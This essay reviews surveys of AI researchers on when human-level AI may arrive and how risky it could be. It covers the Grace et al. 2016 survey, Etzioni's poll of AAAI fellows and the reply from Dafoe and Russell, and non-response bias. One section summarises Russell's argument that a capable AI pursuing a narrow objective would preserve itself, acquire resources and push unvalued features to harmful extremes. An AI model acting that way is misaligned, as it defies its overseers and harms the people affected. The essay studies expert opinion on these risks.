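The investigators also asked about the fast transition to superintelligence that worried Bostrom. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within 30 years. Respondents also rated an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years once AI systems do nearly all research and development. 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chance about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, including 26% who gave it a chance of 20% or less.

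### Russell's argument

The survey included an excerpt from an argument Russell had published in 2014 on the website Edge. Russell's concern is that machines will become good at making decisions, not that they will become conscious. By "good" he means good at achieving whatever objective the machine has. He argues that this objective may not match human values, which are very hard to write down, and that any sufficiently capable machine, like the one in Bostrom's paperclip example, will try to keep existing and gain resources to carry out its task.

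Russell then puts the point mathematically. Suppose a machine can affect *n* features of the world but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*. The objective ignores the remaining features, so the machine will often push them to extreme values if this improves the objective even slightly. A machine told only to cut a factory's costs could let pollution rise to any level that saved a little money. If people care about one of the ignored features, the solution that best meets the objective may be terrible by their standards. Russell compares this with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

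Respondents answered three questions about the argument:

| | Lowest rating | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it point at an important problem? | Not a real problem: 11% | Not an important problem: 19% | Moderately important: 31% | Important: 34% | Among the most important in the field: 5% |
| Value of working on it today, compared to other problems in AI | Much less: 22% | Less: 41% | As valuable: 28% | More: 7% | Much more: 1.4% |
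| Difficulty, compared to other problems in AI | Much easier: 7% | Easier: 19% | As hard: 42% | Harder: 23% | Much harder: 10% |

Grace and colleagues call the fourth rating "important" in their paper, but the questionnaire printout gives the option as "a very important problem". The 34% who chose it therefore expressed a stronger view than the paper suggests. In all, 39% of respondents considered the problem at least very important.

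The excerpt is milder than the outcome question. It refers to "highly advanced AI" and to solutions that may be "highly undesirable" but does not mention extinction, and Alexander remarked on how normal and unthreatening it sounded. A researcher who had seen a program maximise its score in some absurd way could agree that Russell had identified an important problem without expecting it to threaten humanity. But the excerpt also includes the claim that capable machines will try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, which many people in the field had long associated with science fiction. Only 11% said the argument did not point at a real problem.

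### Why an important problem could rank below other work

The first two rows of the table can largely be reconciled. Seventy per cent of respondents called the problem at least moderately important, while 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Somebody who calls a problem "moderately important" may well think that other problems matter more. The 61% who rated it moderately important or lower are close in number to the 63% who ranked work on it below other work, and the 39% who rated it very important or higher are close to the 36% who considered the work at least as valuable as other work. The totals alone don't establish that these were the same people, but they are what one would expect if most respondents answered consistently.

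The second question was also about the value of working on the problem "today". The median respondent who gave a year put an even chance of HLMI 40 years away, and it would be reasonable to expect researchers in 2040 to know far more about what such machines would look like. Some respondents may have thought that nobody could yet do useful work on the problem, and they may be among the 33% who rated it harder than other problems. Others may have thought that ordinary research would solve it along the way, and they may be among the 26% who rated it easier.

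Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, was less inclined to think the answers were consistent. He compared the respondents to people who agree that the poor need necessities more than they need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries because giving the money away would be a lot of work and make them look weird. To show that the respondents' concern fell short of their beliefs, he multiplied three shares. Half of the experts, he wrote, saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, about 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70% accepted Russell's point. The product is 14%, but only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field.

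Two problems weaken the comparison. Multiplying the shares assumes that the three beliefs are unrelated, which Alexander acknowledged he could not check, and the first share is wrong. Grace and colleagues' averaged forecast reached a 10% chance of HLMI after nine years, but a minority who expected HLMI very soon could have made that date earlier. Among respondents who gave a year for a 10% chance, the median was 15 years away, and among those who gave a probability of HLMI within ten years, the median was 1%. Most respondents therefore did not hold the beliefs that would have made their lack of urgency puzzling.

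### The priority of safety research

The safety-priority question first defined "AI safety research" as research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems rather than at making them more capable. It gave four examples: making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Respondents then said how much society should prioritise such research compared with how much it already did.

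Of those who answered, 5% chose "much less", 6% "less", 41% "about the same", 35% "more" and 12% "much more". That adds up to 47% for more and 11% for less, while the text of the same paper gives 48% and 12%. Rounding can explain this difference, since the five percentages in the table add up to only 99%, but it can't explain the figures AI Impacts published for the 2016 survey six years later, which were 49% for more, 13% for less and 38% in the middle. The investigators may have cleaned the data differently the second time. In every version, people who wanted more safety research outnumbered those who wanted less by about four to one, but made up slightly less than half of the total.

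The definition is too broad for the 47% to measure concern about long-term risk. Only one of the four examples is about existential risk. A researcher frustrated that nobody could explain a neural network's mistakes had good reason to choose "more", even if they thought superintelligence was a fantasy. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports a later survey that asked a similar question, warns that different definitions of AI safety might account for differences between its result and the 47%.

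The question also measures the gap between how much safety research people wanted and how much they thought was already happening. Two researchers who wanted the same amount could give different answers if only one of them had heard about the new grants. Respondents could therefore choose "about the same" either because they thought the subject barely worth any attention or because they were pleased with its recent growth.

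### How much respondents had thought about it

Near the end of the survey, respondents reported how much thought they had given in the past to when HLMI, or something similar, would be developed. Each option came with an example:

| Amount of thought | Example in the questionnaire | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | Cannot remember thinking about it | 6% |
| A little | It has come up in conversation a few times | 27% |
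| A moderate amount | Reads something about it now and again | 28% |
| A lot | Has thought enough to have views of their own | 31% |
| A great deal | It has been a particular interest | 8% |

If the examples are read literally, 61% of respondents had not thought about the subject enough to have their own views, although they had just spent several minutes giving probabilities. This may be one reason the wording of the date questions had such a large effect, since people without a settled opinion have to form one from whatever the question brings to mind. The result also makes it less likely that the survey mainly attracted enthusiasts, although the remaining 39% is a high share for a subject that few respondents worked on.

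A different group of 118 respondents said how much people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace (2017) reported in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* that they mostly attributed the concerns to misunderstanding, and that 74 of them described the mistakes. One person sorted the descriptions into categories, putting some in more than one, and another checked the sorting. Thirteen respondents said people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress, ten said people overestimated the state of the art in other ways, and nine said people underestimated how far AI was from open-ended tasks. Eleven objected to the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them. Smaller numbers blamed fiction, poor reporting or the belief that AI would be like a human.

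Grace thought that the three categories about distance expressed the same view, which was that current systems look impressive in the few examples outsiders see, but need very well-specified problems, often fail on slight variations, and are unimaginably far from general intelligence. She tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. But she suspected that some respondents had misjudged the disagreement. In her experience, many AI researchers take for granted that nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, so they assume that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon.

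The question did not specify whose concerns it meant. "People's concerns" could cover both Russell's point about objectives and newspaper stories about killer robots, and some answers clearly fit the newspaper stories better. For example, five respondents complained that people think AI will go outside its programming, whereas in Russell's argument the danger comes from a machine that pursues its programmed objective too well. A respondent could consistently think that most public fear of AI was ignorant and that Russell had identified a very important problem.

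### Two readings of the same table

Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, concluded that there was "broad support" among machine-learning researchers for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. She pointed out that two thirds of respondents considered Russell's problem at least moderately important, a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems, and the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at one in twenty. Nearly half wanted more safety research, and only 11% wanted less.

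A sceptic could use the same table to argue that the field was unconcerned. Thirty per cent of respondents thought that the problem Russell described was either unimportant or not real. Only 8% considered it more valuable to work on than other problems, and the 1.4% who considered it much more valuable were probably two or three people. Half thought the intelligence explosion argument unlikely to be correct. And 52% did not want society to prioritise safety research more than it already did, even though the survey's definition of that research included interpretability and public policy.

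Grace's description fits the premises well. Most respondents accepted that a capable machine with a badly chosen objective would be a problem worth taking seriously, and few ruled out a catastrophe. But "broad support" overstates agreement with the conclusions. A large minority agreed that society should do somewhat more safety research, and hardly anyone objected, but fewer than one in ten agreed that AI researchers should put this problem ahead of their other work. The results are closer to Alexander's summary that large minorities or small majorities accepted the arguments and very few people considered the matter urgent.

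Grace also took the survey to confirm a recent perception that AI risk had become a mainstream concern among AI researchers, which bears directly on the claim about Puerto Rico. Public statements could not settle the question, because they might come from a loud minority. The survey does support the view that there was a good deal of concern in the mainstream by the middle of 2016. But it doesn't show that concern had increased, because Grace and colleagues had no earlier answers from NIPS and ICML authors for comparison.

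## The 2016 poll of AAAI fellows and the dispute about it

In March 2016, two months before the survey of machine-learning authors began, Oren Etzioni polled AAAI fellows about when superintelligence would arrive. Nearly all who answered thought it was more than 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni took this as evidence that experts did not see AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that the poll had not asked about threats, but the figure they offered instead came from only 29 people and counted harms much milder than existential catastrophe.

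### One question for 193 fellows

AAAI's fellows are a senior group who have usually contributed to the field for at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the society sent 193 of them an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf. Its only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the respondent thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows answered, a response rate of 41%.

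| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Superintelligence in this sense is much harder to achieve than the HLMI of the 2012–13 survey, which only had to match a typical human in most professions. The question also named Bostrom. In a comment reprinted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, one fellow called him a "professional scare monger" and the "Donald Trump" of AI. Some fellows may have answered partly according to what they thought of Bostrom.

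The most popular answer covered everything from 2041 onwards. "Centuries most likely. But not never," one fellow commented. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, reported that many would have chosen "several centuries from now" if the poll had offered it. Fellows also had to pick a single period instead of spreading their probability over several. Someone who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 60% chance of it later would probably have ticked the same box as someone certain it was 300 years away. The 0% for the next ten years therefore means that nobody thought that period was the most likely, though some may still have considered it possible.

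### How Etzioni got from dates to threats

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and 92.5% of the respondents did not expect superintelligence within that time. Nature World News' *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes his conclusion that the available data did not support predictions of superintelligence "on the foreseeable horizon".

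The poll supports that conclusion about dates reasonably well. The article's subtitle made a different claim, that few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat. When AI Impacts consulted the article in 2019, the headline was milder but still about threat: "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".

The claim about threat follows from the dates only if a danger more than 25 years away is not worth worrying about yet. Etzioni seems to have believed something like this. In October 2016, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* reported his view that AI was still far too limited to worry about handing it control of the world. In 2020, according to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he similarly proposed watching for signs that general AI was close, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, and worrying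 once they appeared.

He also had technical reasons to think human-level AI was far off. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test. He told Carmichael that none of the 8,000 teams that entered had scored above 60%, even though they answered only the multiple-choice questions. He argued that success at a narrow task such as the board game Go did not carry over to a broad range of tasks.

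In the same interview, however, Etzioni said that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a timescale of 50 to 100 years or more, though he thought it neither urgent nor imminent. His own poll would have recorded only when he expected superintelligence, not his view of the risk.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Dafoe and Russell first argued that Etzioni had missed the point of *Superintelligence*. The book's case rests on what a superintelligent machine might do and on the need to start preparing well in advance. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close, and he thought the experts in his surveys underestimated the probability of late dates. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had pointed to long-term risks from AI, and as far as Dafoe and Russell knew, none of them had claimed that superintelligence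 was imminent.

They then pointed out that the poll had not asked about a threat to humanity, whereas Müller and Bostrom had asked the most-cited people in the field about good and bad outcomes. In Dafoe and Russell's view, Etzioni had accused Bostrom of failing to ask the experts but had not asked them himself.

They also argued that Etzioni's dates were to be expected from the earlier survey, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents had put a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. The published medians support this. Müller and Bostrom reported a median of 2040 for all respondents, who answered in 2012 and 2013, and 2050 for the TOP100. The median TOP100 respondent gave only a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of HLMI, so a fellow with typical TOP100 views would have ticked "more than 25 years".

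The "never" answers match less closely. A quarter of the fellows thought superintelligence would never come. In the 2012–13 survey, 7 of the 170 responses (4%) were that HLMI would never reach a 50% probability, and 28 (16.5%) were that it would never reach 90%. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can expect machines to match typical workers but doubt that they will ever far outdo the best human minds. But the fellows may also have been more sceptical than the earlier respondents, a possibility Dafoe and Russell did not discuss when they called the two sets of results "entirely consistent".

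Their most effective objection was that Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni's reasoning would imply that Russell did not think superintelligent AI was a threat, although he was among the best-known scientists warning about it. This one case shows that the inference is unreliable, but it does not show how many of the other 53 fellows who gave that answer agreed with Russell about the danger.

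Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". The 75% are the respondents who did not answer "never". That claim would also have overstated the results, because people can expect something to happen without thinking it inevitable.

### Is a distant danger a reason to act now?

In part of their reply, Dafoe and Russell defended preparing early, writing that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The comparison is a good objection to the general rule that a danger more than 25 years away can be ignored, but it doesn't settle what to do about AI. People in 2016 already knew what was warming the planet and how to reduce it. Nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would look like, so a researcher could reasonably think that most safety work done so early would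 turn out to be useless.

Dafoe and Russell also recalled that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford described the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story is a good reason not to rely on eminent scientists who say that something will never happen, as 20 of the fellows did. But it is one example, chosen with hindsight, and many technologies that were confidently predicted never arrived. If experts' dates are this unreliable, there is no more reason to trust the dates in Bostrom's surveys than those in Etzioni's.

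Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions often leave out the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not overlooking the value of cheap electricity. They pointed out that Bostrom expected enormous benefits if people managed to control AI.

Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016 and printed below the reply, was conciliatory. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump, said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also wrote that scientists should assess statements about the risk of AI "based on data", and that his article had "offered unique data on this topic". This did not answer the main objection, since his data were about dates. On the remaining disagreements, he wrote that "time will tell".

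### Why a date does not reveal an opinion about risk

Etzioni asked the fellows only about the arrival of superintelligence. How worried someone is about it also depends on how likely they think it is to do serious harm if it arrives. Whether they want action now depends on those judgments and on how long they think preparation would take and whether they think early work would help.

Suppose one fellow thinks there is an 80% chance that superintelligence will eventually be built, probably in about 50 years, and a 20% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. This fellow puts the overall risk at 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. Another is certain that superintelligence will come within 20 years but puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Judging by their poll answers, the second fellow would seem to have more reason to worry, although the first sees a risk 16 times as large.

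Respondents to the 2012–13 survey held similarly varied combinations of views. In the comments published by PT-AI, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called the date of HLMI "completely irrelevant", because what mattered was the impact of HLMI, which could come in 20 years or 500. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories expected HLMI between 2017 and 2025 and did not mention any danger. David Davenport thought machines would likely replace humanity eventually, and that this was "probably a good thing". An anonymous respondent, whose view was closer to Etzioni's, wanted researchers to find some sign that they were on the right track before worrying about the effects on humanity.

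An answer of "never" is better evidence of a person's attitude to risk than "more than 25 years" is. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is impossible has no reason to fear it, though they may still worry about less capable machines. But some of the 20 fellows who answered "never" may have thought there was a small chance they were wrong, and the poll gave them no way to say so.

### More than half of 29 people

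To show that experts were worried, Dafoe and Russell used the individual answers of the TOP100, the most-cited authors in the 2012–13 survey. They reported that more than half of the respondents saw a substantial chance, at least 15%, that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They wrote that Bostrom had "surveyed the top 100 most cited AI researchers" but did not mention that only 29 had answered, so more than half of the respondents could be as few as 15 people.

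The individual answers are no longer easy to find. Müller and Bostrom promised to put them on a PT-AI web page, but in November 2026 that page contained only a reference to their paper, which gives only averages for the outcome question. The TOP100 respondents put an average of 21% on the two bad outcomes together, which is compatible with Dafoe and Russell's figure but does not confirm it. The average would be about 21% if all 29 had given that answer, which would put everyone above the 15% line, but also if ten had answered 60% and the other 19 close to zero, which would put only about a third above it.

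There is no particular reason to doubt Dafoe and Russell's count, but it can support only weak conclusions. If exactly 15 of the 29 respondents answered 15% or more, a single person answering 14% instead of 15% would have removed the majority. Since the other 71 people in the TOP100 did not reply, the number in the whole group who held this view could have been anywhere from 15 to 86.

The figure also combines two very different outcomes, and the milder one accounted for most of the average 21%. A person who gave 15% to "on balance bad" because of unemployment, and 0% to catastrophe, would count towards Dafoe and Russell's majority. Yet their article is about existential risk, and AI Impacts cites it under the headline "Yes, the Experts Are Worried about the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". A later survey of 2,778 respondents, summarised in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete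 by AI?* (2025), gives a more specific result. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to consequences as serious as human extinction.

Dafoe was by then involved in the survey of NIPS and ICML authors, a better source of evidence on the same subject. The survey had closed in June 2016, but its results did not appear until 2017.

The TOP100 answered before the Puerto Rico conference, so if the majority Dafoe and Russell cite is typical of eminent researchers, many of them already took the possibility of a bad outcome seriously.

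### What the poll does establish

Etzioni's poll is good evidence against the idea that leading AI researchers expected superintelligence soon. Of the 80 who replied, 74 thought it was at least 25 years away or would never come. Even if all 113 fellows who did not reply had expected it sooner, those 74 would be 38% of everyone invited. Many readers in 2016 would have benefited from this correction. BioEdge, for example, said Bostrom often made headlines by predicting that its readers might live to be enslaved by superintelligent AI.

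Of the 80 senior researchers who answered the poll, 60 expected superintelligence eventually, including six who expected it within 25 years. Etzioni did not ask whether it would be dangerous or whether anyone should already be working on the problem, so his results cannot show how many fellows shared his view and how many shared Russell's.

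## Who answered the surveys and who did not

Nearly four in five of the machine-learning authors invited in 2016 did not answer the survey, compared with about seven in ten of those invited in 2012–13. If nonrespondents held different views from respondents, the published figures are wrong for the field as a whole. Both teams looked for such a difference, but they compared forecasts of dates and personal details such as seniority, not opinions about risk. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted more safety research, but on fairly mild assumptions about nonrespondents, the share among all invited authors could lie anywhere from the high thirties to the high fifties.

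### How silence distorts a result

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. A low response rate does not produce it by itself. The size of the error depends on how many people were silent and on how much they differed:

error = share who did not answer × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure)

In 2016, 78.5% of the researchers contacted did not answer. This skewed the results only if their views differed from those of respondents. For example, if 47% of respondents wanted more safety research but only 37% of non-respondents did, the share among everyone contacted was about 39%, and the survey overstated support by about 8 percentage points (0.785 × 10).

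The obvious guess is that surveys overstate concern. People who worry about AI have a reason to spend a quarter of an hour answering questions about its future, and people who think the subject silly have a reason to delete the email. The 2012–13 results fit this guess:

| Group | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 65% | 24% |
| PT-AI | 49% | 18% |
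| TOP100 | 29% | 8% |
| EETN | 10% | 6% |

Respondents in groups with higher response rates thought a catastrophe more likely. With only four groups, this pattern could be a coincidence, and it does not show that the more worried members of any one group were more likely to reply. Müller and Bostrom instead explained the response rates by noting that people at their own conferences knew who was asking.

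### Dreyfus's refusal and three late answers

Müller and Bostrom expected that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would ignore them. Their letter to the TOP100 asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of AI who had spoken at the Thessaloniki conference, declined anyway. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that even drawing one up was a waste of time.

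Refusals like this one clearly distort the date forecasts, because Dreyfus would presumably have chosen very late years or "never". Their effect on the outcome question is harder to guess, because someone who thinks the idea of HLMI is misguided has no natural answer to that question.

To find out what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. They left out the AGI group because they thought it leaned the other way, and the Greek association because they could not tell which members had answered. Three of the 28 responded, one from PT-AI and two from the TOP100.

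The two from the TOP100 gave an average date of 2025 for a 50% chance of HLMI, 25 years before their group's median. The one from PT-AI gave a date later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. The published comparisons imply that this person answered 2103 when calculated from the median, but 2083 when calculated from the mean, so at least one figure is wrong. Müller and Bostrom saw no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, though they thought the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

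The three answers show that the nonrespondents were not all sceptics, but little more. If 70% of the TOP100 nonrespondents expected HLMI after 2050, two chosen at random would still both name an earlier year about 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The two TOP100 members who replied were also not a random pair. The other 15 of the 17 ignored the second request too, and people who reply when pressed by a personal email probably resemble the original respondents more than they resemble Dreyfus. Müller and Bostrom published only the three respondents' dates, so the follow-up does not show whether the TOP100's 8% estimate for catastrophe was too high.

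### Who was missing in 2016

To check whether respondents differed from non-respondents, Grace and colleagues looked up 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 non-respondents on academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | 0.01 |
| Mean years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 | Below 0.001 |
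| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.02 |
| Undergraduate study in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
| Undergraduate study in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 0.28 |
| Undergraduate study in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups came from the same population. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the differences in citations, years in the field and gender are statistically significant, but the regional differences are not.

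Grace and colleagues describe the differences in all these traits as small. That is fair for region but understates the difference in citations, since non-respondents had 65% more on average. A few very highly cited people can dominate such a mean, but the gap remains on a logarithmic scale, which limits their influence. On that scale, the averages correspond to roughly 365 citations for respondents and 600 for non-respondents. Established researchers were therefore less likely to respond than newcomers.

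A shortage of senior respondents distorts a result only if senior researchers hold different opinions from the others. Grace and colleagues found that citations and seniority did not predict when respondents expected HLMI, but they published no such test for the outcome question, the questions about Russell's argument or the safety-priority question.

The nearest substitute is a check from the 2023 survey in the same series. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that most demographic traits had little influence on how good or bad respondents expected HLMI to be, though women gave less probability to the extremes. This is reassuring about the outcome question, but the data were collected seven years after the 2016 survey, and the investigators did not report the same check for the safety-priority question.

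The gender gap in responses, at least, can have had little effect on the results. Women made up about 9% of those invited in 2016 and 5.4% of those who answered. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to want more safety research, weighting them by their share of those invited would raise the 47% who wanted it by less than one point.

A bigger problem is that researchers' opinions about AI risk may affect whether they answer. Two researchers of the same age with the same number of citations can disagree completely about the risk, and their Google Scholar profiles do not show their opinions. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out bias from things they had not measured.

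### How far the silent could move the 47%

Without assumptions about the people who did not respond, the survey establishes very little about the whole population. The software randomly chose which respondents saw the safety-priority question, so the 47% share who wanted more safety research can reasonably be applied to all 352 respondents, which gives about 165 people. The share among all 1,634 invited authors could then be anywhere from about 10% (165 ÷ 1,634), if none of the 1,282 nonrespondents wanted more, to about 89% (1,447 ÷ 1,634), if all of them did.

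Neither extreme is believable, because it would require all 1,282 nonrespondents to agree on a question that split the respondents almost evenly. Assuming that nonrespondents held the same views as respondents gives 47% again, but ignores the possibility that people's views affected whether they answered. It is more informative to assume that people who wanted more safety research were *r* times as likely to answer as everyone else. The true percentage is then 100 × 47 ÷ (47 + 53*r*).

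| How likely people who wanted more safety research were to answer, compared with others | Share of all invited authors who wanted more |
|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 23% |
| Twice as likely | 31% |
| One and a half times as likely | 37% |
| Equally likely | 47% |
| Two thirds as likely | 57% |
| Half as likely | 64% |

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked through a similar example in a discussion below Grace's (2024) post on the 2023 survey, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. Christiano pointed out that if worried people had been three times as likely to answer, the true share would be about 20%. He thought such a large effect implausible because the invitation had described the survey as being about progress in AI. The largest demographic differences in response were about 1.5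 to 1. Using those as a guide, he estimated that the true share might be 30% or 50%.

A commenter called lilly trusted the survey much less, writing that response rates below about 70% generally raise concerns about bias and that some leading medical journals ask for more than 60%. Lilly suspected, partly from two computer science professors' descriptions of their colleagues, that many AI researchers were not concerned about risk and had never opened the survey. Grace asked why this impression should be less biased than the survey.

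Neither side had direct evidence of what non-respondents thought. Christiano's estimate is more useful because it gives a specific figure that can be disputed, but opinions could affect response more strongly than age or workplace does. His better argument is that people could not have refused the survey because of its questions on extinction, since the invitation did not mention them. The 2016 invitation was just as vague, so allowing for a response bias of up to 1.5 to 1 in either direction seems reasonable for that survey too, which gives a range of 37% to 57%.

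Respondents who wanted more safety research outnumbered those who wanted less by four to one. That lead is more robust to nonresponse bias than the 47% figure, because the two groups could be equal in the whole population only if people who wanted more were over four times as likely to answer as people who wanted less.

The vague invitation could limit self-selection only until people saw the questions. About a quarter of those who agreed to take part in 2016 left before the outcome question, and some of them may have found the preceding questions on an intelligence explosion ridiculous. In October 2025, Grace defended the survey series in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, pointing out that 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the last page. The 2016 survey seems to have lost more people partway through, so this defence does not fully apply to it.

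Another of her arguments is stronger. Among 2023 respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey out of passion for it. A rougher test is possible for 2016, when 8% of respondents said that the timing of HLMI had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, removing them would lower the share who wanted it only from 47% to 42%. Committed activists therefore cannot account for the result. The test cannot measure the effect of people who disliked the subject too much to answer.

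One table in the 2023 paper is too unreliable to use for this question. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. But another table gives a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group were above 10%.

### Objections to the survey series

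The 2023 results drew wide press coverage, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected several researchers' complaints about them. One came from Thomas Dietterich, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference and won one of its grants. He read the questions but declined to answer because many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and, in some, respondents had to assume that HLMI would be built. He wanted funding for research that would carefully assess each risk and benefit.

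Dietterich's reasons for refusing were quite different from Dreyfus's. Someone with Dietterich's views might well have chosen "more" on the safety-priority question while giving catastrophe a low probability. If people like him refuse, a survey could both overstate fear of extinction and understate support for safety research.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not answer because she generally ignores strangers who email her asking for more work. She guessed that such surveys attract junior people who get less email, which is what the 2016 comparison shows. Some respondents disliked the survey. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted answering because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

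Mitchell also objected to the choice of conferences, which the organisers had expanded from two to six in 2023 while still leaving out FAccT and AIES, the main meetings on AI and ethics. This problem is separate from non-response, because even a perfect response rate would not have included people who were never invited. Grace and colleagues had acknowledged in their 2017 paper that NIPS and ICML authors might not represent AI as a whole. They cited a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, close to their own 2057. But they added that the groups might still differ on other subjects, which would include risk.

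Other critics objected to the survey's backers. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. The 2016 survey was tied even more closely to the Puerto Rico conference, since its paper acknowledges support from the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the conference, and Open Philanthropy, which added to the grants. These organisations had an interest in showing that concern about AI had become mainstream, and the survey they supported was the best available on that question.

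Grace replied in the FAQ that money for such surveys was easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to respondents, and she thought it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to reintroduce it for the funders' sake. Her reply is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty, but a weaker one to Dietterich's complaint that people who care about extinction write questions about extinction.

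AI Impacts also has some evidence on whether the organisers' names attract sympathisers. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and some with no logos. Every version had a response rate of 8–9% before further reminders. She did not consider this a careful experiment, and the logos could still have affected which people replied. In the 2016 survey, the names did not appear until the last page.

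### Response rates in other surveys

The 2016 response rate looks low, but later surveys of the same kind of researcher did slightly worse.

| Year | People surveyed | Invited | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | TOP100 | 100 | 29% |
| March 2016 | AAAI fellows | 193 | 41% |
| May–June 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | 1,634 | 21.5% |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 3,030 | 17% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | About 4,271 | 17% |
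| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 18,459 | 15% |

Grace's FAQ adds a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was about 50% larger than the 2023 one but had a response rate of 4%. The 2023 investigators cite an analysis of 199 surveys on various subjects, in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. These comparisons show that the organisers did about as well as could be expected, but they do not make nonrespondents any more likely to agree with respondents.

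Much the same groups were less likely to answer the later surveys. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) compared respondents to the 2019 survey with 446 non-respondents and reports that respondents were more likely to work in universities and had a lower h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on the same survey, also reports these differences and likewise concludes that the bias was not at a concerning level. In the 2023 survey, people in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invited author, people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment than those from North America and Europe (10% compared with 5%), so underrepresenting them would make a survey understate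 concern.

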